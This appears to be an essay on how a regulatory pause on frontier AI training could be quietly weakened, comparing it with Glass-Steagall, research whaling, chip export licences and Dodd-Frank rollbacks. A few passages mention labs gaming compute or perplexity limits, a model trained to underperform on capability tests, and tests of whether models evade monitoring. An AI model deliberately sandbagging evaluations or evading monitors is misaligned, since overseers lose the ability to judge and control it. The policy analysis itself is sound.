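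Suppose resuming AI training carried a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that killed a million people, but would lead to medicines that saved 5,000 lives. The expected loss would be 100 lives, so approval would be the better choice. But an official who approved it would take the blame for a disaster, while one who refused would face little criticism for the 5,000 deaths. Nobody could estimate the real numbers this precisely, which would make refusal even easier to defend.

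Other groups might encourage the agency to keep the pause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and healthcare providers, and that capture by AI companies is not the only danger for a central regulator. Keeping the pause to protect lawyers' fees would fail the public, just as ending it to please the labs would.

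Patients have sometimes overcome this kind of caution. In 1988, AIDS activists who knew which experimental drugs they couldn't get surrounded the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters to demand faster access, and the agency did speed up its procedures. During an AI pause, patients could hardly organise in the same way around drugs that AI systems haven't discovered yet.

Congress could require the agency to give reasons for refusals as well as approvals, and to decide by a deadline. Congress would also have to choose what happens when the agency misses the deadline. If the application were approved automatically, a company could overwhelm the staff with documents and wait. If it were rejected automatically, a nervous official could refuse it by doing nothing. Sending overdue cases to an independent scientific panel would avoid both problems, provided the panel had its own staff and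 the power to demand the company's data.

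## Weakening a restriction without repealing it

A pause could stay in force for years under an agency that industry had not captured and still stop very little. Better algorithms could make its limits obsolete, a president could exempt the largest companies, or Congress could keep moving the start date.

### Drift, conversion and other routes

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, examined why American social programs protected people less than they had in the 1970s, although Congress had openly cut few of them. He attributed much of the decline to drift, in which a rule's effects change because circumstances change while its text stays the same. For example, a 1974 law on employee benefits barred states from regulating health plans financed directly by employers. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time, but companies then rushed to set up such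 plans, which made it harder for states to help the growing number of uninsured people. To stay free of state regulation, employers only had to prevent Congress from revising the clause.

In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen argued that scholars tended to miss gradual changes like these or dismiss them as minor adjustments. Their types include drift, conversion and layering. The table adds three more direct routes and gives a hypothetical example of each under a pause.

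| Route | What changes | Example under a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The world around the rule | Better algorithms produce stronger models within the same compute limit |
| Conversion | The purpose people use the rule's words for | Companies develop products under an exception for safety research |
| Layering | The other rules around it | Congress creates a separate license for defense models |
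| Waiver | Who has to obey | The agency lets one named lab exceed the limit |
| Delay | When the rule applies | Congress moves the start date back a year |
| Weak enforcement | The chance of a penalty | The agency stops inspecting data centers |

Weak enforcement can be the hardest kind of weakening to see. Suppose an illegal training run is worth $500 million to a company and the fine is $2 billion. If the agency catches 40% of violations, the expected fine is $800 million and the company has reason to obey. If budget cuts reduce that to 20%, the expected fine is $400 million and breaking the law is profitable. In 1992 Congress disabled a legal procedure by forbidding the federal firearms bureau to spend money on applications from people with felony convictions who wanted their gun rights back. The procedure stayed in the law, but for decades the bureau could not process their applications.

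### Why opponents avoid open repeal

According to Hacker, how opponents weaken a policy depends on how easily they can get what they want under the existing rule and how hard it would be to replace. When new legislation is difficult, he expects conversion if officials have a lot of discretion and drift if the rule is precise. Layering is more likely if Congress can pass new laws but the old policy has strong defenders. A pause that set an exact compute limit would therefore be most exposed to drift, while one that banned "dangerous" development would give officials room to reinterpret the word.

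Open repeal is hard in the American system because so many people can block it, as Farrell (2005) emphasises in *Layering and Drift* when discussing Hacker's work. But they can block an update just as easily. With the same even odds that let an open-ended pause survive repeal seven times in eight, a bill to tighten an outdated limit would also fail seven times in eight. The status quo advantage therefore protects the wording of the pause even if the pause is no longer effective.

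Drift is also hard to blame on anyone, because it looks natural. Sometimes it is, and Hacker accepts that legislators may fail to foresee it. Drift is more likely to be deliberate if someone proposed an update and the industry organised to defeat it.

Hacker's evidence comes from popular programs with many recipients. A pause would have no recipients, so AI companies might have less reason than the welfare state's opponents to avoid a direct attack. They could also weaken the pause quietly first and seek repeal later. Hacker expects that quietly weakening a policy can make it easier to repeal, because it loses supporters.

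### Banks and the revenue limit

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell and trade securities. It barred many banks from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in the securities business, but did not define "principally".

In 1987 the Federal Reserve let affiliates of several large banks deal in some securities that banks could not, as long as the business brought in no more than 5% of an affiliate's revenue. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% in 1997. The Federal Reserve argued that the wording of the law allowed a limited amount of this business and, later, that the affiliates had shown they could manage the risks. Banks complained that they were losing corporate customers to the securities markets.

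Because the limit was a share of revenue, affiliates could also expand their restricted securities business by adding business that was already legal, such as trading government bonds. An affiliate with $1 billion in revenue from such legal business could earn about $53 million from restricted securities under the 5% limit and $333 million under the 25% limit. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned a large investment bank and insurance companies. Under existing law, the new company would have had to sell some of its businesses, but Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in November 1999.

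People disagreed about whether the Federal Reserve was undermining the Glass–Steagall Act or modernising it. Wallach (2014), in *Competing Institutional Perspectives in the Life of Glass–Steagall*, finds that those who thought the act stood for the separation of two industries saw drift. Others treated it as one part of a larger body of banking law and saw regulators adapting that law to new conditions. Courts slowly came to accept the second view, although the act's fixed text still limited what regulators could do.

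Wallach also notes that for almost all of the act's history, its most prominent defenders came from the securities industry, which wanted to keep banks out of its market. Securities firms and investment funds repeatedly sued regulators, but they only slowed the change, and an AI pause would be fortunate to have defenders with as much money. Hirsch and Pozner (2016), in *Shattering Glass-Steagall*, compare such a regulatory settlement to a truce, which the losing side may break once it is strong enough.

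### Whaling for science

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. But the 1946 whaling convention let governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and required them to process the carcasses as far as practicable. Japan began killing whales under an Antarctic research program in 1987 and sold the meat. It killed about 6,700 minke whales over 18 seasons, then about 3,600 more in the first eight seasons of a second program that began in 2005.

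Japan argued that scientists needed dead whales to study their age, diet and numbers, and that the results could show whether commercial whaling was sustainable. Australia challenged the second program at the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan had not issued the permits "for purposes of scientific research". It asked whether the program's design and size were reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to establish the government's real motives. It noted that Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine whales.

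Japan cancelled the next Antarctic hunt but returned in late 2015 with a new program to kill 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, which also ended its Antarctic hunt. The moratorium is still in force.

The research exception weakened the moratorium but did not make it useless. Whalers killed tens of thousands of whales a year in the 1960s, while Japan's research programs killed roughly a thousand a year at their height. Japanese whaling was small and depended on government support, so this is not an example of a rich industry buying influence. It shows how a research exception can preserve ships, crews and customers until a restricted activity can resume. A research exception to an AI pause could preserve training teams in the same way.

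### Licenses to sell chips to China

The United States loosened its limits on AI chip sales to China through licenses, without a vote in Congress. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips, and officials normally refused. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could sell there without a license. In April 2025 the government required licenses for the H20 too, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant them. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

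In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has about six times the processing power of the H20, if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Its conditions included testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

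Officials argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker. They also pointed out that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Critics replied that China was short of computing power and that the chips would help its developers catch up. China's government discouraged some purchases, which suggests that it took the risk of dependence seriously. The sales eroded the restriction if they did more to help Chinese developers catch up than to keep them dependent, but otherwise they were a better way to pursue the same aim.

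Licensing can also become stricter again, as it did with the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. But a share of the revenue gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If a pause agency could grant waivers in return for 25% of the revenue from new models, a president who wanted the money might side with the labs.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 but gave developers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit until August 2026 to comply with its rules on risk management, data and human oversight. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. A European Commission spokesman ruled out pausing the Act, but in November the Commission proposed postponing these rules by up to 16 months, to December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Parliament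 and the member states agreed to a postponement in 2026.

The Commission's main justification was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready, and they were indeed late. But Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the act before it was fully in effect. They also report that a code of practice for general-purpose models became weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights were optional.

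A missing standard can be both a good reason to wait and a convenient excuse. Company staff sit on the committees that write the standards, so they could prolong a delay by disagreeing, though that doesn't mean they did. Legislators who want a pause could avoid the problem by writing simple interim rules that apply until the detailed ones are ready. The EU did apply its first obligations for general-purpose models on schedule, in August 2025.

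### A compute limit that loosens by itself

A pause would be especially vulnerable to drift if it limited the number of operations a company may use to train a model. Suppose Congress sets the limit at 10^26 operations and the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months. After two years it would have halved three times, so a company could use 10^26 operations to train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 at the start, even though the law had not changed. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, Congress would have to lower it to 1.25 × 10^25.

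The eight-month rate is only an illustration, though it matches a well-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and put the halving time at about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Over two years, that range would loosen the limit by a factor of about 3 to 28. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what companies have since gained from later stages of training.

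Nobody has published an equally direct estimate for 2026, but progress has probably sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests of AI grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. That measures progress from all causes, including bigger computers, so we can't turn it into a halving time. The computing used to train recent models is more informative. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A limit at that level would have allowed them from the start. The Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25 might have covered them, depending on how far below 10^26 they were.

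Companies can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries assumed better AI would come from larger training runs. He thought pretraining, the first stage of training, might no longer produce large gains. That view looks out of date, because OpenAI's recent models have improved a great deal at that stage. But his warning about the laws still applies, since companies can now make progress both through pretraining and by letting models compute for longer.

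### What counts as training, a new model or safety work

Companies might also stay under a limit by changing which operations they count. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text (pretraining), then by having it attempt tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). Generating those attempts looks like ordinary use of the model, so a company could argue that only the later adjustment of the model is "training". Suppose a project takes 4 × 10^26 operations and 80% of them go into generating attempts. By the company's definition, training used only 8 × 10^25 operations, which is under the limit.

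The meaning of "a new model" matters just as much. If the limit applies to each model separately, a lab could train one with 9 × 10^25 operations, call another 9 × 10^25 an update, and repeat this every few months. Counting all the computing since the model's first version would stop that, but the lab could then use the old model to write training data for a new one and start counting from zero. The EU AI Act's preamble covers part of this problem by counting pretraining, the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning towards a model's total.

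An exception for research would be harder to define, because almost everything AI labs do is research. Some safety researchers sincerely believe they need more capable models to learn how such models deceive people or escape control, but the same models could also be worth billions as products. The whaling judgment suggests testing whether a project's size and design fit its stated purpose. An agency could ask the lab why a smaller model wouldn't be enough, require it to publish its findings, and forbid it to sell the model or use it to develop others. The last condition would remove much of the temptation to misuse the exception, as a ban on selling whale meat might have done for whaling.

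### The dispute over perplexity

Regulators could avoid some of the trouble with counting operations by measuring what a model has learned. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

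Perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If the probability is one in two, its perplexity is 2. A company that finds a more efficient way to train gets a lower perplexity from the same amount of compute, so a perplexity limit would catch an improvement that a compute limit misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

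Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models.

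| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which are more capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. A perplexity limit that OpenAI adopted in 2023 might therefore have stopped almost none of its models before 2026.

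Perplexity limits would also weaken over time, though perhaps more slowly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, two years under a limit would still allow about one year of normal progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or if labs put all their effort into improvements the limit still allowed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

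*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but would find it harder to judge a lab that began training its models to predict several words at a time or divided text into different units. Either change could be honest research and still make the old measure meaningless.

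Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm, because it would give labs a standard they could improve as people found its flaws. They would want a third party to judge compliance and technical auditors to read the training code and data. They worry more that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that labs would accumulate better algorithms they were not allowed to use. A single waiver could then release several years of progress at once, so waivers would become more valuable to companies, and more dangerous, the longer the limit lasted.

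Kaplan's alternative combines a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to get around than any single number. A lab could still train a model to do badly on the tests, but legislators could reduce this problem by keeping a compute limit as well. The three measures could also disagree, and legislators could reduce that problem by making a lab stop when it exceeds any one of the limits.

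### Updating rules, expiring waivers and public registers

Congress could prevent some drift by writing the update into the law. If the compute limit halved automatically every eight months, companies would have to win a vote to stop it, and supporters would only have to block that vote. But a fixed schedule could also lower the limit too far. After four years, a limit of 10^26 would have fallen to about 1.6 × 10^24. At Barnett's 2023 price, a training run of that size costs $1.6 million. The pause would then cover many universities and small companies. Each would have a reason to oppose it, and their complaints would be justified if algorithms had improved more slowly than expected.

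An agency could adjust the limit more sensibly, but it could also use its discretion to weaken the limit, as happened in American banking law. Wallach describes a rule that applied once a bank's parent company owned 25% of another firm. Companies found ways to control firms with 24%. In 1970 Congress closed the gap by letting the Federal Reserve decide when a company had control. In 1987 the Fed used its discretion over another phrase to start letting banks back into the securities business. Congress could instead let the pause agency tighten the limit on its own but require a congressional vote to loosen it. A limit set too low would then be slow to correct, so I would also guarantee a vote in Congress whenever an independent scientific panel recommended a higher one.

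Waivers do less damage if each one names the company, the purpose, the amount of computing and an end date. End dates also keep waivers from accumulating. If an agency grants ten new waivers a year, there are 50 after five years if they are permanent, but never more than 20 if each lasts a year and the agency renews half of those in force. Congress could also cap the total computing allowed under waivers, much as the chip policy capped sales to China. Companies would then compete for shares of that total, and each would have a reason to expose a competitor's weak application.

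A public register would list every waiver, every large training run and every new interpretation of the rules, with the agency's reasons. Safety groups with few staff could check the register more easily than they could follow hundreds of private meetings. Some details would have to stay secret, but the register could still show who received permission, for how much computing power and until when.

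Publicity alone may not be enough to protect a restriction. Japan reported its research permits to the whaling commission, whose scientists reviewed them, and the hunts were known around the world. The hunts still continued for 27 years before a court ruled against them, which it could do only because Australia had the right to sue. Defenders of a pause would need a similar right, held by a public advocate, a state government or another country that had signed the agreement.

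## The Dodd-Frank Act from 2010 to 2026

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Like an AI pause, the law was meant to prevent a disaster by putting costly limits on a rich industry. Banks have now had sixteen years to get those limits loosened. They have won substantial concessions, sometimes with votes from the party that wrote the law, but most of it is still in force.

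### What Congress required in 2010

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act in July 2010, while unemployment was still above 9% and the bank bailouts were fresh in people's minds. The final text had passed the House by 237 votes to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39, with three Republicans in favour in each chamber. Voters were less divided than their representatives. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, six in ten Republican voters supported tighter bank regulation at the time.

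The act applied its strictest oversight to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve had to run regular "stress tests" to check whether these companies could survive a severe recession. The companies also had to keep enough easily sold assets to cover withdrawals and write "living wills" explaining how they could close without a bailout. Other parts of the act barred insured banks from most trading on their own account (the Volcker rule), moved much of the trade in derivatives into clearing houses, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

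Much of the later fighting has been about capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $10 of capital and $90 of borrowing can lose $10 and still repay what it owes. Capital costs a bank more than borrowing, so banks would rather hold less of it. Regulators set capital requirements partly under Dodd-Frank and partly under an international accord called Basel III.

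### The rulemaking and the swaps provision

Congress left most of the details to regulators, which gave banks hundreds of rules to lobby over. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on Dodd-Frank. By September 2013, agencies had missed 61% of the 280 rule deadlines that had passed. Congress also contributed to the delays. Republicans had refused to expand the agencies' budgets much, and Congress had kept two rival market regulators that Representative Barney Frank wanted to merge, because farm-state members were attached to one of them. Regulators finished the Volcker rule in December 2013, more than two years late.

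Banks won their first important change to the statute in 2014. The change concerned swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. Dodd-Frank required banks to move some of their swaps trading into separate companies without access to deposit insurance or emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. These companies would need their own capital, which would make the trading less profitable.

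In October 2013 the House voted 292 to 122 to remove most of this requirement, with 70 Democrats in favour. The New York Times had found that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. The Senate did not take up the bill, but in December 2014 congressional negotiators added its text to a $1.1 trillion spending bill that kept the government open. That bill passed the House 219 to 206 and the Senate 56 to 40, and Obama signed it despite objecting to the change.

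This was not purely quiet politics. Few voters had heard of the provision, but Senator Elizabeth Warren's attack on the change made national news before the vote. The change passed anyway because defeating it meant risking a government shutdown. The banks also had a reasonable case. Ben Bernanke, while chairman of the Federal Reserve, had doubted that moving swaps into another part of the same company would make the company safer.

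### The 2018 law

In June 2017 the House passed a much more sweeping bill, the Financial CHOICE Act, without a single Democratic vote. The Senate never voted on it. Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, instead wrote a narrower bill with 19 co-sponsors from both parties. It passed the Senate by 67 to 31 in March 2018 and the House by 258 to 159 in May. Seventeen members of the Senate Democratic caucus and 33 House Democrats voted for it.

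The table gives the asset thresholds before and after, from the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*.

| Requirement | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests run by the Federal Reserve | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Stress tests run by the company | $10 billion | $250 billion |
| Living wills, liquidity rules and capital planning | $50 billion | $250 billion |
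| Risk committee | $10 billion | $50 billion |

The Federal Reserve could apply the requirements in the middle two rows to a company with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets if it thought that necessary. The eight American banks that matter most to the global financial system stayed under the strict rules whatever their size.

Supporters talked mostly about much smaller banks. The Richmond Fed's *Debating the 2018 Banking Regulatory Bill* recounts that they cited a 14% fall in the number of small banks since Dodd-Frank, and that Senator Jon Tester of Montana said this had reduced lending to small businesses and rural communities. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so Dodd-Frank can't have been the main cause. But the bill did let small banks file simpler reports and be examined less often, and their trade association, the Independent Community Bankers of America,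 lobbied hard for it. Almost every member of Congress has small banks in their state or district. Several of the Democrats who voted for the bill, including Tester, were also up for re-election in 2018 in states Trump had won.

Warren called the help for small banks a smoke screen. Better Markets, a group that favours strict financial regulation, calculated that the bill would deregulate all but 13 of the country's largest banks. The regional banks that would benefit had lobbied for the higher threshold for years, and they would have had a harder time winning it without thousands of small banks on their side.

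Some of the easing was justified. Barney Frank and Daniel Tarullo, the governor who had led bank regulation at the Federal Reserve under Obama, both thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. But raising it in line with nominal US GDP, which grew by about 37% between 2010 and 2018, would have taken it to only $69 billion. Regulators had also learned nothing that clearly showed a $200 billion bank to be safe. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would slightly increase the chance of a large bank failing.

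### The 2019 rules and Silicon Valley Bank

In October 2019 the Federal Reserve used its new discretion to sort banks with more than $100 billion in assets into four categories. Banks in the lowest category, mostly those below $250 billion, would face a stress test every two years instead of every year, and many would no longer have to meet the standard liquidity requirement. Governor Lael Brainard, a Democratic appointee, cast the only vote against the change.

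Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, was one of the banks that gained. In 2015, when it had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that the bank's business carried little risk. The bank passed $50 billion in 2017 and roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Because of the change in the law, the stricter standards began to apply to it only in 2021, and its first stress test by the Federal Reserve was not due until 2024.

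The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it on 10 March.

### The dispute over why the bank failed

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who had been slow to see its problems and act on them. But he also blamed the 2019 rules and a softer approach to supervision. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. Barr estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December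 2022, and 17% short two months later.

In a separate report that September, the Federal Reserve's Inspector General found that the bank's managers had let it grow too fast and had managed its interest-rate risk badly, and that supervisors had not adapted as the bank became larger and more complex. The recommendations concerned supervision, not the 2018 law. This weakens Barr's case a little, but the report was meant to explain the loss and assess the supervisors, so it did not fully test whether Congress had set the right threshold.

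Critics of Barr's view have stronger arguments than the Inspector General's silence. The 2022 stress test used a scenario in which a recession lowered interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The bank might have met the liquidity rule by rearranging its assets, and the rule was designed for a month of withdrawals, not the loss of a quarter of deposits in a day. Michelle Bowman, another governor, complained that one board member had produced the review and that the others had not reviewed it before publication. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's job when the rules changed, denied that the changes had caused the failure.

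Two other banks that failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, also had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. But neither had a holding company, so most of the stricter standards would not have applied to them even before 2018. Signature's directors included Barney Frank, who had joined its board after leaving Congress.

The old rules would probably have forced Silicon Valley Bank to deal with its liquidity problems earlier, though they might not have saved it. Its supervisors had 31 open findings against it when it failed, so they could have done more under the rules they had.

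### The tightening that never took effect

President Biden asked regulators to restore stricter rules for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, and Warren introduced a bill to repeal the main parts of the 2018 law. Congress never voted on her bill, and the looser version of Dodd-Frank now had the advantage of being the status quo.

In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They expected the main capital requirement to rise by 16% overall (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026) and by 19% for the largest banks (Roland, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, 2026).

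Banks fought this plan publicly with television advertisements, including during football games, warning that it would make mortgages and business loans more expensive. Some housing and civil rights groups also objected to parts of it. In September 2024 Barr outlined a weaker version that would have raised requirements for the biggest banks by 9%, but regulators had not adopted it when Trump returned to office. Barr gave up the vice chairmanship in early 2025 but remained a governor, and Trump gave the post to Bowman.

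### Stress tests and capital in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise its stress tests, partly because of recent changes in administrative law. According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the hypothetical recessions used in the tests. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the capital requirements based on the tests until 2027 so that it could revise its models first. Barr (2026) dissented because the freeze kept those requirements at "outdated levels" when the Federal Reserve could have used that year's results.

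The 2026 stress test still took place, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that 32 banks could together absorb nearly $708 billion in losses and stay above the legal capital minimums. The banks then paid shareholders a record amount, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on a Chinese financial news site.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve finalised the changes on 30 September by six votes to one. The Fed will ask for comments on the scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍, the averaging starts in 2028, and officials expect it to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr, who cast the vote against, said the changes would significantly weaken the tests. Banks can plan better if they know what the test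 will contain, but they can also arrange their business to suit it, much as AI developers could if a pause agency published its safety tests in advance.

The capital proposals of March 2026 go further. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomes them as a replacement for the 2023 plan. Barr dissented, and calculated in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that the proposals, together with the stress-test changes and a looser leverage rule from 2025, would lower capital requirements for the eight most important banks by 6%, or $60 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives a range of 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank.

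One argument in the dissent shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change erodes a rule or corrects it. The biggest banks must hold extra capital, and the amount depends partly on how much they rely on short-term borrowing, which can vanish in a panic. Officials meant this factor to make up 20% of one of the scores that determine the extra capital, but it made up about 30%. The proposal would bring it back to 20%. Barr replies that the factor came out higher because banks relied on such borrowing more than officials had realised, and that this is a reason to require more capital.

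The biggest banks disagreed about how to divide a reduction that regulators were already offering. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about one change to the formula for short-term borrowing, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it.

One proposal would tighten the rules by making regional banks count most unrealised gains and losses on their investments towards their capital. The Congressional Research Service expects this to raise their capital requirements by 2.6%, though other changes would more than offset the increase. Barr supports the proposal, which responds to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. However, it would have missed most of that bank's losses, because about $15 billion of them were on bonds the bank had promised to hold until they matured, which the proposal excludes.

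Bowman told a House committee on 1 December that the capital rules would be final shortly. According to EconoTimes, she is also preparing to adjust the Federal Reserve's own dollar thresholds every five years. Senator Katie Britt has a bill to index bank thresholds too (Williams 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter over time because it catches more banks as the economy grows, whereas a fixed compute limit becomes looser. Banks therefore want automatic updates, but AI companies would have good reason to oppose them.

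### The forecast of 2013

Patashnik and Zelizer expected the financial industry to seek "a diluted financial reform law" instead of full repeal, because repeal would create uncertainty and some regulation gave the banks cover. They thought voters could not be relied on to protect the act, since its benefits were too diffuse and too far in the future. They also expected the act's opponents to gain an advantage as time passed after the crisis.

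This was a good forecast of the result. After the 2016 election Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that banks were not asking Congress to repeal the whole act, and the sweeping House bill failed while the narrower one passed. But the forecast was that the industry would get some of what it wanted, with no date given, so it was hard to get wrong. The forecasters also had Wall Street in mind, while the main winners in 2018 were regional banks. They worried that a law passed on party lines would face years of partisan attack, but Democrats helped pass both important amendments.

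They were less sure about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which they thought could become powerful if it earned a reputation for helping consumers. The bureau did return billions of dollars to consumers. But in 2025 the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding from the Federal Reserve by almost half. Consumers who had benefited did not organise well enough to prevent this.

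### How well the argument explains the record

The table sets the main changes beside the party in power.

| Year | Change | Direction | Who was in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Congress repeals most of the swaps provision | Looser | Democratic president and Senate, Republican House |
| 2018 | Congress raises the thresholds | Looser | Republicans |
| 2019 | Federal Reserve sorts banks into four categories | Looser | Mostly Republican appointees |
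| 2023 | Regulators propose higher capital | Tighter, never adopted | Mostly Democratic appointees |
| 2025–26 | Federal Reserve loosens leverage rules and stress tests, and proposes lower capital | Looser | Republican president, Bowman in charge of supervision |

Banks lobbied throughout, so lobbying alone can't explain why regulators tightened rules in one period and loosened them in another. Changes in party control explain that better. Lobbying may explain why only the loosening lasted. Regulators still hadn't finished the 2023 plan after eighteen months, while they adopted the 2025 leverage rule about six months after proposing it. But removing a requirement is usually quicker than writing one, and Barr's opponents also won an election.

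Fading memory of the crisis may explain the 2018 vote, which came a decade later, but it explains the other cases less well. Congress rolled back the swaps provision only four years after passing it, and the 2023 plan began to lose support within months of three bank failures. An AI accident during a pause might therefore renew public attention without producing a stricter law.

The Democrats who joined Republicans in passing the 2018 law may have agreed with Crapo that the threshold was too low, or they may have feared offending local banks shortly before an election. The law would be a correction in the first case and a victory for concentrated interests in the second, but many senators probably had both motives. This would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture without evidence that the industry's pressure changed votes.

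Much of the act has survived. Banks still write living wills, trade many derivatives through clearing houses and obey a looser Volcker rule. The law firm Freshfields notes that regulators expect capital to remain "substantially higher" than before the crisis even if all the March proposals take effect. The banks in the 2026 test had capital worth 12.8% of their risk-adjusted assets. If they all cut that capital by 6%, the ratio would fall to about 12.0%. The largest banks had a ratio of between 5% and 6% in early 2009, so on this rough measure the cut would undo about a tenth of the improvement.

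Such a ratio does not measure weaker enforcement. Barr reports that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. Fitch, a credit-rating company, warned that gradual easing across several rules could add up, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. More deregulation may follow, as a bill was moving towards a House vote in July with changes that committee aides hoped would attract Democrats (Williams 2026, *Bank deregulation package inches toward House floor*).

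### How a pause would differ

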